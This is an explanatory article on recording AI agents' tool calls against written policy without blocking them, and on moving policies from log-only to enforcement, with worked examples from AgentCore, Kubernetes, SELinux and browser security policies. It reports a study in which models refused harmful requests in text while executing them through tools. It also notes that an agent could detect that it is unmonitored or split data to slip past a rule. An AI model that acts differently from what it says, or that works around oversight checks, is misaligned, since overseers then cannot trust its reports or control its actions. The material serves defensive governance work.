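# Recording an AI agent's actions against policy without blocking them

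## What does it mean to record an agent's action without blocking it?

Recording an AI agent's action without blocking it means checking the action against a written policy, storing the result of the check, and letting the action go ahead whatever the result. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and move data between business systems, and an agent doing any of this can break the company's rules. Vendors of software for supervising agents call the record-only setting log-only, dry-run, audit, monitor or shadow mode. The term "observe mode" covers all of these, and its counterpart is enforce mode, in which the result of the check decides whether the action proceeds.

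A language model on its own only produces text. It acts on the world through tool calls, which are structured requests for outside software to do something, such as send an email or query a database. The model writes the name of a tool and the details of the request, and the program around the model runs the tool and returns the result. The model then picks its next step. A check can happen after the model writes the request and before the program runs the tool. The place where it happens is called an interception point, and it is often a gateway that carries all the traffic between the agent and its tools.

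The check has to look at the tool calls because the agent's text doesn't reliably show what it did. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models with simulated tools and found that all six sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through a tool. One model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while it called tools, with forbidden settings, to query patient data and export documents. They counted 219 such cases even among runs whose instructions told the model to verify authorization first.

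A policy here is a versioned, machine-readable set of rules about which actions the agent may take. Comparing an action with the policy yields a verdict: allow, deny, require approval, or undecidable if needed information is missing. A verdict affects the action only through enforcement, which can stop, change or hold it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) bases its design on separating decision from enforcement. One component decides, and separate controls on the network, identities, devices and data carry out the decision. Besides refusing an action, the system can pause, defer or roll back the action, pass it to a human, alter the request, or narrow the agent's permissions. Observe mode keeps the deciding component and disconnects the controls that enforce its decisions.

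### Forty customer records

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent that can look up accounts and send email. While working on a complaint, the agent assembles a file of 40 customer records and makes a tool call to email it to an address outside the company. The policy forbids sending customer records to an outside address without a person's approval, and nobody has approved this email. The verdict is "require approval" whether the agent misread the request or followed an instruction that someone planted in the complaint.

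Cartagena and Teixeira ran their test scenarios in three settings, which they call Unmonitored, Observe and Enforce. The same settings can be applied to the email.

Without a check, the email goes out. The mail server probably keeps a delivery entry, and the agent's own log may contain the tool call, but neither record is linked to the rule, so the retailer finds out only if a customer complains.

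In observe mode, the gateway checks the call against the policy, records the result and passes the call on. The email still goes out, and the 40 customers are as exposed as they would have been without the check. But there is now a log entry showing that this agent tried to send 40 records to that address, that the rule required an approval, that none existed, and that the gateway let the call through. If an employee reads the entry within the hour, the retailer can ask the recipient to delete the file, warn the customers and take the email tool away from the agent. If nobody reads it for a month, it still helps to establish what was sent. The agent sees no sign of the recording. In Cartagena and Teixeira's Observe setting, the instructions, tool descriptions and tool responses were identical to those in the Unmonitored setting.

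In enforce mode, the gateway reaches the same verdict but holds the email until a person approves or refuses it, and records the hold in the entry. The 40 records stay inside the company in the meantime. The agent receives a message that the call did not go through, which is its first sign that any check exists. If the outside address belonged to a delivery contractor who needed the file that morning, the hold makes 40 parcels late.

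The verdict is the same in observe and enforce mode, and only the outcome differs. Cartagena and Teixeira relied on the shared verdict when they scored each attempt before enforcement acted, so that they measured what the model tried to do in both settings. It therefore helps to distinguish the attempted effect from the realized effect. The attempted effect is the change the action would cause if it succeeded as requested, here 40 records arriving at an outside address. The realized effect is the change that occurred, as confirmed by a stated source such as the mail server. In observe mode the two usually coincide, but the email may have bounced because of a mistyped address, and a gateway that saw only the request cannot detect this.

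### Two senses of "non-blocking"

Compliance staff tend to take "non-blocking" to mean that nothing enforces the verdict, while programmers tend to take it to mean that the agent carries on without waiting for the system to write the record. A system can have either property without the other.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, has separate settings for blocking a request and for recording that it broke a rule. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes three options for such a request: Deny refuses it, Warn reports the failure to the sender, and Audit adds the failure to the stored event for that request. If a rule limits a program to five copies and the operator chooses only Audit, a sixth copy still starts, and the event shows that it broke the rule.

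The other switch described in Kubernetes' *Auditing* controls how those events reach storage. In "batch" mode, the default when events go to an outside service, the server collects events in a buffer and sends them in the background, by default up to 400 at a time and after at most 30 seconds. The buffer holds 10,000 events by default, and the server drops any that overflow it. In "blocking" mode, the server waits to respond until it has processed each event. "Blocking-strict" mode does the same, but the whole request also fails if logging fails when the request arrives.

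Now combine the switches. With Audit and blocking-strict, a request that breaks the five-copy rule succeeds, while a perfectly harmless request fails because the server could not log its arrival. With Deny and batch, the server refuses the forbidden request, but the event about the refusal sits in memory for a while and may never reach storage. Applied to the customer email, the four combinations look like this:

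| | The action does not wait for the record | The action waits for the record |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict not enforced** | The email leaves at once; the entry follows, or goes missing | The email leaves as soon as the entry is in storage |
| **Verdict enforced** | The gateway holds the email; the entry about the hold follows, or goes missing | The gateway stores the entry and holds the email |

A system in the top right cell never stops an action for breaking a rule, but it can stop any action when its storage fails. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), written for US government computers that handled classified data, lists what a system may do when its audit storage fills up. The system may switch to temporary storage, slow down, halt until someone frees space, or stop auditing if the administrator decides to. The guide accepts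 a full stop and reboot as valid but warns that this creates a severe threat of denial-of-service attacks, since anyone who can fill the log can then bring down the machine.

The two senses are still linked in one way, because the gateway must have a verdict before the tool runs in order to enforce it. In enforce mode, the agent therefore always waits for the check, though not necessarily for the check to be recorded. In observe mode, the check can also happen later, on a copy of the call.

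### A governance record and a debugging log

Most agents already produce logs, which developers keep for debugging. These logs record prompts, tool calls, error messages and timings. For the customer email, a log line might record the time, the email tool's name, the recipient, the attachment's size and the mail server's response.

That is close to what NIST, the US standards agency, recommended for security purposes in 1997. Its *Audit Trails* says an entry should give the time of an event, the user behind it, the command and the result, and suggests that an email application might also record each message's sender, recipient and length. These details are useful, but they do not refer to any rule. A reader who does not already know the retailer's policy on customer records cannot tell the entry about the 40 records from the entries for the thousand ordinary emails around it.

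A governance record is a structured entry that links one attempted action to the policy that governed it, the verdict, and what the system did about the verdict. Without these records, the retailer could sometimes work out the verdicts afterwards from the debugging log, but it would need a copy of the policy as it stood that day and would need to know whether an approval existed at that moment. It would also need the contents of the attachment, or at least a note of what kind of data it contained, since an 18-kilobyte file could be a customer list or a product brochure. If any of these is missing, the verdict should be "undecidable". Governance records also cover uneventful actions. An entry with the verdict "allow" is evidence that the check ran on that action, whereas a debugging log could show no complaints because no check ran at all.

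Tallam describes audit as the production of evidence for auditors, regulators and people investigating incidents, "not logging tagged for compliance". This is a design aim, and the paper leaves testing against live agents to others. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a developer and an auditor can use the same entry. An entry is a governance record if it contains the rule and the verdict, wherever the company stores it.

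### Where the idea comes from

Observe mode for agents combines two earlier practices. The audit trail is the older one, and the 1987 guide gives most of the reasons for keeping it. The trail should let administrators review patterns of access, discover repeated attempts to bypass the protections, and notice when someone uses privileges beyond their own. It should also act as a deterrent, which the guide says works only if people know about the trail. When an attempt to bypass the protections succeeds, the trail should help assess the damage. Entries had to state whether the event succeeded or failed. NIST added a reason that applies directly to agents. A control cannot prevent people from using what they have legitimate access to, so somebody has to look at how they use it. In NIST's example, one employee in a personnel office prints far more records than the others, possibly to sell them,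 although each printout is within the rules.

Audit trails ran permanently, alongside controls that did block actions, but they seldom recorded whether an action broke a particular rule. Security software that could test a policy in advance added that information. SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, has three modes that closely match the three settings in the email example. According to Red Hat's *SELinux states and modes*, enforcing mode is the default. In permissive mode, the system acts as if it were enforcing the policy and logs denials, but doesn't actually deny anything. Disabled mode neither enforces the policy nor logs denials. Operators can also make one part of the system permissive, such as the web server, and keep enforcing the policy on the rest. Red Hat says permissive mode can help with developing and debugging a policy, but does not recommend it for production. For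 machines that have been running without SELinux, Red Hat's *Permanent Changes in SELinux States and Modes* advises starting in permissive mode, checking the log for denials, and switching to enforcing mode if there are none.

A permissive log can undercount violations. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux to permissive mode* notes that the system logs each denial message only once. An agent under a recorder of that kind could mail out the customer file ten times and leave one entry. This does no harm to an administrator who wants to know which rules need fixing, but it would badly mislead someone trying to work out how much data had left.

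Web browsers have a similar mechanism. A Content Security Policy is a list, sent by a website to the browser, of the sources from which a page may load scripts and other material. *Content Security Policy Level 2* (2016), a specification from the web standards body W3C, also defines a header called Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only, which lets a site test a policy without enforcing it. The browser reports each violation to an address the site has chosen but still loads the material. Once the site's operators trust the policy, they can start enforcing it. Browsers must enforce policies sent under the ordinary header and monitor those sent under the report-only header, so a site can keep an old policy in force while it tries out a stricter one. According to MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*, the report-only header has no effect without a reporting destination, which puts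 the site back in the "no check" setting.

Early browser reports also did not state whether the browser had blocked the material or only reported it. Site owners had to mark the mode themselves and update the mark whenever they changed the policy, and Helme's *csp reports now indicate their disposition* notes that many forgot. Browsers later began to fill in a field for the mode, which is either "enforce" or "report" according to MDN's *CSPViolationReport*. The same omission would be a serious problem for the retailer. If an entry gives the verdict "require approval" but leaves out the mode, a reader can't tell whether the email is still waiting in the gateway or has already delivered 40 customer records to a stranger's inbox.

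## How does observe mode work, and how does a policy move from it to blocking?

A gateway in observe mode does the same work as one in enforce mode until it would have to block a call. It first intercepts the call between the agent and the tool. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which Amazon's cloud business AWS offers for running agents, this happens outside the agent's code. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* presents this as an advantage because the check works the same way however a developer has built the agent.

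Next, the gateway puts the call into a standard form, because tools label their inputs differently and a rule can only refer to fields with fixed names. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, AgentCore's rules refer to a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context that contains the tool's parameters. For the retailer's email, the action is sending an email, and the context contains the recipient and attachment. A rule about customer records also needs a field for the kind of data in the attachment.

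The gateway then evaluates the policy, writes the verdict to a log and forwards the call unchanged. Because it evaluates the policy before the tool runs, the operator can later start blocking by changing a setting. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes "prospective" systems, which evaluate an action before it runs, from "retrospective" ones, which evaluate the logs afterwards. The paper calls retrospective systems purely detective. They support audits and late escalation but cannot satisfy a regulation that requires prevention. They are the only option when a company uses somebody else's agent service and gets logs but cannot intercept calls. A gateway in observe mode also prevents nothing until the operator turns on blocking.

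GitLab, whose platform hosts and manages software code, has a dashboard in beta that collects agents' activity after it happens. It covers GitLab's own agents and outside coding agents that run on developers' machines. A background job sends sessions from two of the outside agents, Cursor and Codex, every 30 minutes. For Claude Code, GitLab installs hooks, which are small programs that run at set points in the agent's work. The dashboard lists which agents ran, who used them, which projects they touched and which tools they called. A company can use it to see whether developers use the agents it approved, which many companies can't do at present. But GitLab doesn't describe any policy check before an action. If a Codex session deletes a database at 10:01, just after the job has run, GitLab receives the record at about 10:30, too late for any setting on the job to have prevented the deletion.

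### AgentCore's two switches

AWS made AgentCore's policy feature generally available on March 3, 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). An operator writes policies that each permit or forbid certain requests, stores them in a policy engine and attaches the engine to a gateway. The engine allows a request only if at least one policy permits it (default-deny) and none forbids it (forbid-wins). An engine with no policies therefore denies every request (AWS, *Policy authoring guide*).

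There are two separate switches, and confusingly both have a setting called LOG_ONLY. The engine can be in ENFORCE or LOG_ONLY mode, and each policy in it can be ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY. The defaults are ENFORCE and ACTIVE, so an operator who touches neither switch gets blocking. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* sets out the four combinations:

| | Policy is ACTIVE | Policy is LOG_ONLY |
|---|---|---|
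| **Engine is in ENFORCE** | The policy counts towards the decision, and the gateway carries the decision out | The engine logs what the policy would do; the active policies still decide |
| **Engine is in LOG_ONLY** | The policy counts towards the decision, but the gateway only logs the decision | The engine logs what the policy would do; the gateway blocks nothing |

The engine switch is meant for a company that wants to watch its whole set of policies before enforcing any of them. The policy switch is for adding one new rule to a set already in force. Using the engine switch to test a single new rule would stop the gateway from enforcing all its existing rules during the test.

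The setup in the top right cell can also surprise newcomers. AWS guarantees that a request gets the same decision as it would if the log-only policy did not exist. If a company creates an enforcing engine and sets all of its first policies to LOG_ONLY to avoid blocking anything, the engine makes decisions as if it had no policies, so default-deny blocks every tool call.

Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, tried the engine switch during the preview in December 2025. The test policy limited refunds to $1,000, and a script requested one refund of $500 and one of $2,000. Both went through. The application logs for both requests contained "Successfully processed request" and differed only in the amounts, so they gave no sign that the policy would have denied the larger refund. The verdict appeared only in the trace, a step-by-step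 record of how the software handled one request, which an operator must have enabled. The trace recorded the decision on the $2,000 refund as DENY and gave the reason that no policy had permitted it. It also listed the gateway's mode as LOG_ONLY, which made clear that the refund had gone ahead, whereas the early browser reports left doubt about whether an action had.

### Counting the decisions a policy would have changed

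AWS now reports log-only results in traces and as metrics in CloudWatch, its monitoring service. LogOnlyMatches counts the requests to which a log-only policy applied. LogOnlyDecisionFlips counts the requests where the policy would have changed the decision. The two counts can differ because an active policy may already have denied a request that the log-only policy matched.

Let *A* be the set of active policies and *D(A, r)* the decision they give on request *r*. For each log-only policy *p*, the engine computes *D(A + p, r)*, the decision with *p* added to the active set. If this differs from *D(A, r)*, *p* has flipped the decision on *r*. Because of forbid-wins, a forbid can only flip an allow to a deny. A permit can only flip a deny to an allow, so its flip count measures how much more the agent could do after promotion.

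AWS calls the flip count the key signal for promotion because "a sustained zero means promoting the policy will not block current traffic." AWS also lists some limits. A policy change takes a few seconds to reach the evaluation, so observation doesn't start as soon as the command is issued. The lists of matching and flipping policies stop at 1,000 entries per request, but the metrics still give complete totals. The evaluation of log-only policies can also be incomplete, in which case entries may be missing. If the metric that reports these cases, LogOnlyEvalIncomplete, is above zero, the flip count may be zero only because the evaluation did not finish.

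### Redactions and approvals

Some products have verdicts that alter a call or hold it for a person, and observe mode affects these in ways that are easy to overlook. AI Agent Assembly is an open-source gateway for agents. AI Agent Assembly's *Sandbox / Dry-Run Mode* gives the outcomes for each verdict:

| Verdict | Enforce mode | Observe mode |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The action proceeds | The action proceeds |
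| Deny | The gateway blocks the action and returns an error | The action proceeds; the gateway logs a shadow event |
| Redact | The gateway removes the sensitive content | The gateway forwards the content unredacted and logs a shadow event |
| Requires approval | The action waits for review | The action proceeds; the gateway logs a shadow event |

A shadow event contains the verdict, the reason the gateway would have given and a flag that marks it as a dry run. Redaction rules need the most care in observe mode. The project's sample policy, for example, includes a rule that removes strings resembling access keys from a tool's output. In observe mode, the agent receives the working key, which can then appear in anything the agent writes or sends. If a company switches a redaction rule from enforce to observe to debug it, real data loses that protection.

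The gateway stores neither the raw content nor the redacted version with the shadow event. This keeps keys from leaking through the log, but an investigator can learn from it only that a redaction rule matched and has to find out elsewhere which key the agent saw. The standard audit listing hides shadow events unless an operator requests them with a special option, so an empty listing doesn't mean that the gateway would have blocked nothing.

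The Agent Assembly command that starts an agent in observe mode also sets an environment variable to the mode's name, so that other tools can display it. A coding agent that can run shell commands can presumably read the variable too, and so learn that the policy won't block its actions.

### How long to watch

The usual path to enforcement is to observe, adjust the policy and then enforce it. ShadowAudit, a small project that puts a policy gate around an agent's tools, suggests three questions to guide the adjustment in its documentation, *Observe Mode Rollout*. Would the policy have denied calls that the agent needs? Would it have asked for approval of safe calls? Would it have allowed dangerous calls that no rule covers? Answering the last question requires reading the allowed calls as well, because a count of would-be denials doesn't include them.

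Agent Assembly recommends a week of observation for a new policy, and AWS suggests days or weeks of production traffic. It is possible to be more exact. Suppose the retailer adds a log-only rule that forbids sending more than ten customer records to an outside address, and the flip count is still zero after 3,000 requests. Let *p* be the true share of requests that the rule would block. If the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − *p*)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

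*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%.

If the true share of flips were above 0.1%, a window of 3,000 requests would contain at least one flip more than 95% of the time. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the 95% upper bound on the share after *n* requests without a flip is roughly 3/*n*. One flip in 3,000 requests raises the bound to about 0.16%.

Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the traffic and on how much harm a wrongly blocked request does. At 20,000 requests a day, that bound allows up to 20 blocked requests a day. To lower it to two a day, the retailer would need 30,000 requests in a row without a flip.

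The independence assumption is weak because an agent's calls come in bunches. If the 3,000 requests came from 60 tasks of 50 calls each, and the calls within a task closely resemble one another, the retailer has in effect observed 60 cases. The bound is then 3/60, so up to 5% of tasks could trigger the rule. An affected task might have most of its calls blocked, so the share of blocked calls could also be far above 0.1%. The window must also resemble the future. Three thousand requests from a quiet fortnight in February give no bound for the week before Christmas, when the retailer sends files to contractors it uses at no other time.

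A zero can also mean that the rule is broken. If the rule's author misspelled the name of the email tool, the rule matches nothing and produces the same zero as a correct rule that no request has yet broken. LogOnlyMatches is also zero in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. An easy way to tell them apart is to send some requests that the rule should catch, as Kanno did with the $2,000 refund.

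### Choosing a threshold

Some AgentCore policies use a guardrail, a classifier that scores content from 0 to 1 for risks such as violence or prompt attacks. The operator chooses the score at which the policy applies. Lowering this threshold catches more threats but also blocks more legitimate requests. AWS recommends starting in log-only mode with a plausible threshold such as 0.7, collecting scores from real traffic, and comparing them with human judgments of the same messages.

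Two useful measures for the comparison are precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful messages that the policy flags. Suppose 10,000 messages include 50 harmful ones. At a threshold of 0.7, the policy flags 60 messages, 40 of them harmful, for a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%. At 0.5, it flags 120 messages, 46 of them harmful, so precision falls to 38% and recall rises to 92%. Lowering the threshold would stop six more harmful messages but block 54 more harmless ones, and precision and recall alone can't determine whether that is a good trade.

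For operators who have no labeled messages, AWS advises reading samples from the high scores (0.8 to 1.0), the low scores (0 to 0.2) and the uncertain middle (0.4 to 0.7). Adding the range from 0.7 to 0.8 would be sensible, since a threshold of 0.7 only just catches those messages. An operator should also check that low scores are reported at all, because AWS says in one place that the policy emits a score for every request, and in another that the metric gives the score for a matched policy. If only matches produce a score, the operator can't use a trial at 0.7 to find out what a threshold of 0.5 would do.

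AWS's sample command for the last step both lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.65 and promotes the policy to blocking. The trial's flip count was measured at 0.7, and the 0.65 version starts blocking without ever having run in log-only mode, although the collected scores should give a fair idea of what it will do. Agent Assembly's advice is better here. It recommends running the adjusted policy in observe mode for another short window before enforcing it. ShadowAudit offers a faster alternative, in which the recorded calls are exported and replayed against the revised policy.

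### Promotion and demotion

Switching a policy from observing to blocking is quick. In AgentCore, the operator changes the policy's mode to ACTIVE, and the policy keeps its name, identifier and content. In Agent Assembly, the new mode applies from the next check. An action that has already passed the check stays under the old mode, so the log briefly contains actions under both modes.

Moving a policy back to LOG_ONLY is just as easy, and AWS presents this demotion as a normal part of a policy's lifecycle. Demoting a forbid lets the requests it blocked through again, but demoting a permit does the opposite, because a permit in log-only mode no longer permits anything. If it was the only policy that allowed the email tool, default-deny then blocks every email. Somebody who demotes policies in a hurry to get a stuck agent moving could easily make the problem worse.

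Switching on enforcement can also block people for what they did before a rule existed. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which more than 12,000 developers at PayPal reach language models. The gateway controls which models people may use and how much they spend, but does not yet cover tool calls. It always tracks usage, while enforcement has separate switches for the whole company and for each pilot group. New controls run first in shadow mode, where people can see how much of a limit they have used but nothing stops them. The paper's reason for this order is that a spending rule applies to the whole current period, including money spent before the rule existed. If an administrator enables a monthly cap directly on the 25th, it can immediately block everybody who is already over it.

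They also recommend warning people before blocking them, typically with an email at 90% of the limit. Because a policy change takes time to reach every server, the gateway reports the saved version separately from the version in force, so administrators can tell when blocking has taken effect.

### When the flip count misleads

AgentCore tests each log-only policy with all the active policies but without the other log-only policies. Two new policies that will work as a pair are therefore not tested together during the trial.

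Suppose the retailer's agent may currently email customers and nobody else. The retailer wants it to email the delivery contractor too, but without customer lists. It adds two log-only policies: a permit for emails to the contractor, and a forbid for any email with more than ten customer records. During the trial the agent tries to email the contractor 300 times, and 120 of the emails have a customer list attached. Default-deny stops all of them. The possible decisions are:

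| Policies in force | 180 emails without a list | 120 emails with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Current active policies | Deny | Deny |
| Active policies and the new permit | Allow | Allow |
| Active policies and the new forbid | Deny | Deny |
| Active policies and both new policies | Allow | Deny |

The permit gets 300 flips. The forbid gets none, because everything it matched was already denied. An operator who relies only on these counts will promote both policies and expect 300 emails to go out. Only 180 will, because the forbid blocks the other 120 despite its count of zero. That is the right result if the retailer wrote the forbid correctly. But if the forbid is too broad and covers every attachment, its count is still zero, and the contractor receives no delivery schedules. AWS doesn't state this consequence, but it follows from evaluating the policies separately.

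The retailer can avoid this problem by promoting the forbid first, which changes nothing for these emails because they are already denied. The permit's trial then takes the forbid into account. The permit still matches 300 requests but flips only 180, because the forbid blocks the other 120. Promoting the permit first would also reveal the interaction, but customer lists could leave the company before the forbid took effect. The retailer could also write the pair as one policy, a permit with an exception, so that the engine can't separate them. Replaying recorded calls against the complete new set of policies, as ShadowAudit does, would also catch the problem.

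AgentCore also analyzes policies mathematically when an operator attaches them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a permit for refunds under $100 to gold customers and a forbid on all refunds under $500 to gold and platinum customers. The analysis detects that the forbid completely cancels the permit. The analysis is less likely to help with the contractor, because a forbid that removes only part of what a permit allows is the ordinary way to write an exception.

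### What observation cannot show

When a gateway blocks a call, the agent gets an error message. It might then give up, ask a person, or split the 40 records into four emails of ten, each of which the rule allows. The observation log contains none of these responses, because in observe mode the first email succeeded and the agent moved on.

Within each task, the log is a fair prediction of what would happen under enforcement up to the first call that enforcement would have denied. The agent made its later calls after that one went through, and it might have made different ones if the call had been blocked. Ten flips in one task could therefore mean ten blocked calls, or one blocked call followed by a different approach. This uncertainty mostly goes away if a task has no flips, since enforcement would have denied nothing and the agent would have had no reason to change course.

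"Mostly" is necessary because when an agent asks AgentCore's gateway which tools exist, the gateway leaves out any tool that the policies would always deny. A promoted forbid that rules out a tool completely can therefore change the agent's plans without causing any denials. This filtering also makes a log-only permit hard to test if no active policy allows the tool, because the agent doesn't see the tool and will hardly ever call it.

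When a rule depends on earlier actions, the observe-mode log can undercount the calls that will be blocked after promotion. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules such as permitting a share sale only if an approval came within the previous hour, and the retailer could write its approval rule for customer records in the same way. The engine keeps a history for each session, recording a permitted action as a "response" once it completes and a denied action as an "error". Suppose a second rule lets the agent close a complaint only after its email to the contractor has gone out. In observe mode the email completes and presumably enters the history as a response, so the complaint closes. The log then shows only the email as a call that would be blocked. After promotion the gateway denies the email, the history contains an error, and the second rule blocks the closing of the complaint as well.

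Promoting a temporal policy may interrupt unrelated tasks, because promotion is an update. Adding or updating a temporal policy ends the open sessions on its engine, and the next request in each session fails with a conflict error. Promotion is probably best done when few agents are working.

Errors in evaluating a policy also have different effects before and after the switch to blocking. At PayPal, if the gateway fails to evaluate a spending policy in shadow mode, it logs the error and lets the request through. Under enforcement, the same error causes a denial. A forecast of blocked requests therefore needs to include evaluation errors from the trial as well as would-be denials.

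Teams can learn how an agent reacts to a denial only by actually denying it an action, so some add a stage between observing everything and blocking everything. PayPal can enforce policy for one pilot group while other groups stay in shadow mode. Agent Assembly lets an operator set the mode for individual agents, so the retailer could enforce the email rule on one customer-service agent for a week. PGXN's *ADR-003* (2026), a design note for a PostgreSQL database extension, starts new installations in log-only mode and recommends enforcement in production after a shadow period. It also adds a "guide" mode that turns a denial into advice. The retailer could use this mode to see whether the agent removes the customer list when told to, though an agent that ignores the advice may still send all 40 records.

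## When is recording enough, and when must an action be blocked?

A company loses something when it blocks a legitimate action by an agent or lets an illegitimate one through. Which loss is larger depends on how often the policy flags harmless actions and how much of the damage from a real violation somebody can repair after reading the log.

### Scoring a proposed action

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy describe a policy as a function that returns the probability that an agent's next action would break a rule:

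π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

*A* is the agent, *P* is its path so far in the task, and *s* is the action it proposes. Σ is what the company knows about all its agents together, such as which agents have read which data. In practice, most policies return only 0 or 1. The retailer's rule on customer records, for example, returns 1 for the email with 40 records if the path contains no approval. Other policies return graded scores, and one of the paper's examples scores an outgoing email higher the more sensitive the data the agent has read.

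The probability that an action breaks at least one of *n* policies is then

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ).

If two policies return 0.1 and 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. This is correct only if the violations are independent. If every violation of the first policy also violates the second, the true probability is 0.2, and if the two never occur together, it is 0.3.

The error is small with two policies but grows with the number of policies. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a score of 0.64, although the true probability could be as low as 0.05 if all twenty react to the same risk. The paper says at one point that the score "does not grow artificially" as policies are added, but it also lists as an open problem that many low scores together may block an action that no single policy would have blocked.

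The company's aim is to get as much value as possible from its agents' tasks while keeping the expected number of violations within a risk budget *B*:

maximize E[Σ *u*] subject to E[Σ *v*_T] ≤ *B*,

where *u* is the value of a task and *v*_T is the score at the task's last step. A budget of 0.1 means that the company tolerates, on average, 0.1 violating tasks completing at any moment. Blocking every task would meet any budget but produce no value.

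Using the score at the last step causes a problem in observe mode. Suppose the agent sends the 40 records, which scores 1, and then closes the complaint, which scores 0. The task ends with a score of 0, so the leak doesn't count against the budget. To track its budget in observe mode, a company would have to use something like the highest score along the path.

The paper treats checking after execution as only a fallback. In observe mode, the gateway instead checks the action before execution but doesn't block it. The paper recommends this for new policies and calls it "flag-only mode". It gives better evidence than checking the logs later, because the gateway can look up whether an approval existed at that moment. An alert can also reach an employee within seconds.

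### A break-even rule

The risk budget counts all violations equally, so a leaked customer list uses as much of it as a mislabeled support ticket. According to a footnote in the paper, it is trivial to weight each kind of violation by the harm it does. Those weights make it possible to work out when a flagged action is worth blocking.

Let *p* be the chance that a flagged action is a real violation, *H* the harm a violation does, *r* the share of that harm that the company can still undo, and *C* the cost of stopping a legitimate action. Letting the action through has an expected cost of *p*(1 − *r*)*H*, because with probability *p* it does harm, of which the share 1 − *r* is permanent. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The company should therefore block when

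*p*(1 − *r*)*H* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

or, after rearranging, when

(1 − *r*)*H* / *C* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

The lasting harm, in multiples of *C*, has to exceed the right-hand side, which is the number of false alarms for each real violation.

In an example with invented figures, a gateway checks 100,000 actions and flags 95% of violations and 4% of legitimate actions. The table compares the results when violations are rare and when they are common.

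| | 1 violation in 1,000 actions | 1 violation in 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 95 of 100 | 9,500 of 10,000 |
| Legitimate actions flagged | 3,996 of 99,900 | 3,600 of 90,000 |
| *p* | about 2.3% | about 73% |
| Break-even ratio of lasting harm to *C* | about 42 | about 0.38 |

The check is equally accurate in both columns, but the break-even ratio differs by a factor of more than 100. Suppose holding the retailer's email makes 40 parcels late and costs $5 a parcel, or $200 in total. When violations are rare, blocking is worthwhile only if the lasting harm exceeds about $8,400, or $210 for each customer in the file. When one action in ten is a violation, perhaps because somebody is sending the agent malicious complaints, that threshold drops to $76 for the whole file.

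When violations are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few violations. If the gateway caught all 100 violations, the ratio of false alarms to violations caught would only fall from 42 to 40. If it flagged 0.4% of legitimate actions instead of 4%, the ratio would fall to 4.2. This is a good reason to correct a rule in observe mode before using it to block actions.

Holding an action for approval usually costs less than refusing it, but a reviewer has to check every flagged action. The reviewer sees 43 requests for each real violation. Suppose a short delay costs the retailer $10 and each review costs $3. If the reviewer always decides correctly, holding the email saves money once the lasting harm exceeds about $550. But *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* warns that people under time pressure may approve without really looking. If the reviewer approves half of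 the violations, the break-even point doubles to $1,100.

The rule needs a real probability for *p*, which many systems don't have. Kyvvu, the paper's example software, treats policy scores as severity ratings because nobody has enough labeled data to turn them into probabilities, so a score of 0.7 can't be used as *p*. The retailer can estimate *p* by running the rule in observe mode and having someone judge a sample of the flagged actions. *H* is harder to estimate this way because the worst violations may never occur during the trial. The rule also uses averages, so a company that a single leak could ruin should block sooner than the rule requires.

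### How much can be undone?

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. There must be a full record of the earlier state. Whoever undoes the action must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The email with 40 records fails the last condition as soon as it arrives. The recipient may delete the file when asked, but the retailer can't verify that no copy exists.

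They sort actions into five classes. R0 covers actions that only read, R1 covers actions after which the earlier state can be restored exactly, and R2 covers those that can be corrected except for a limited difference the company accepts. R3 includes destructive actions within a closed system. R4, the most severe, includes any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders, even if the sender can later delete the message.

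The draft ratings cover 536 tools, of which 333 are R0 (read-only) and 115 are R4 (irreversible). R4 tools make up 57% of the 203 that do more than read, so a company that blocked only irreversible actions could end up blocking most of its agent's useful tools. These are counts of tools, not calls, and the ratings are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe.

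Undoing an action can also do new damage if other people have since built on the result. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then restored the saved copy. The restored file matched the original, but the second writer's work was lost. Merging the versions instead kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. The longer a log goes unread, the more later work is likely to build up, so *r* tends to fall with time.

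Looking only at the command can easily lead you to overestimate *r*. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences, since reverting a file on a developer's machine doesn't retract a release that already contains it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what the agent knows from what it has changed in the world. An operator can always delete the email from the agent's memory, but that doesn't help the 40 customers. The paper also counts an action as irreversible if a remedy exists but costs too much.

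### The case for blocking

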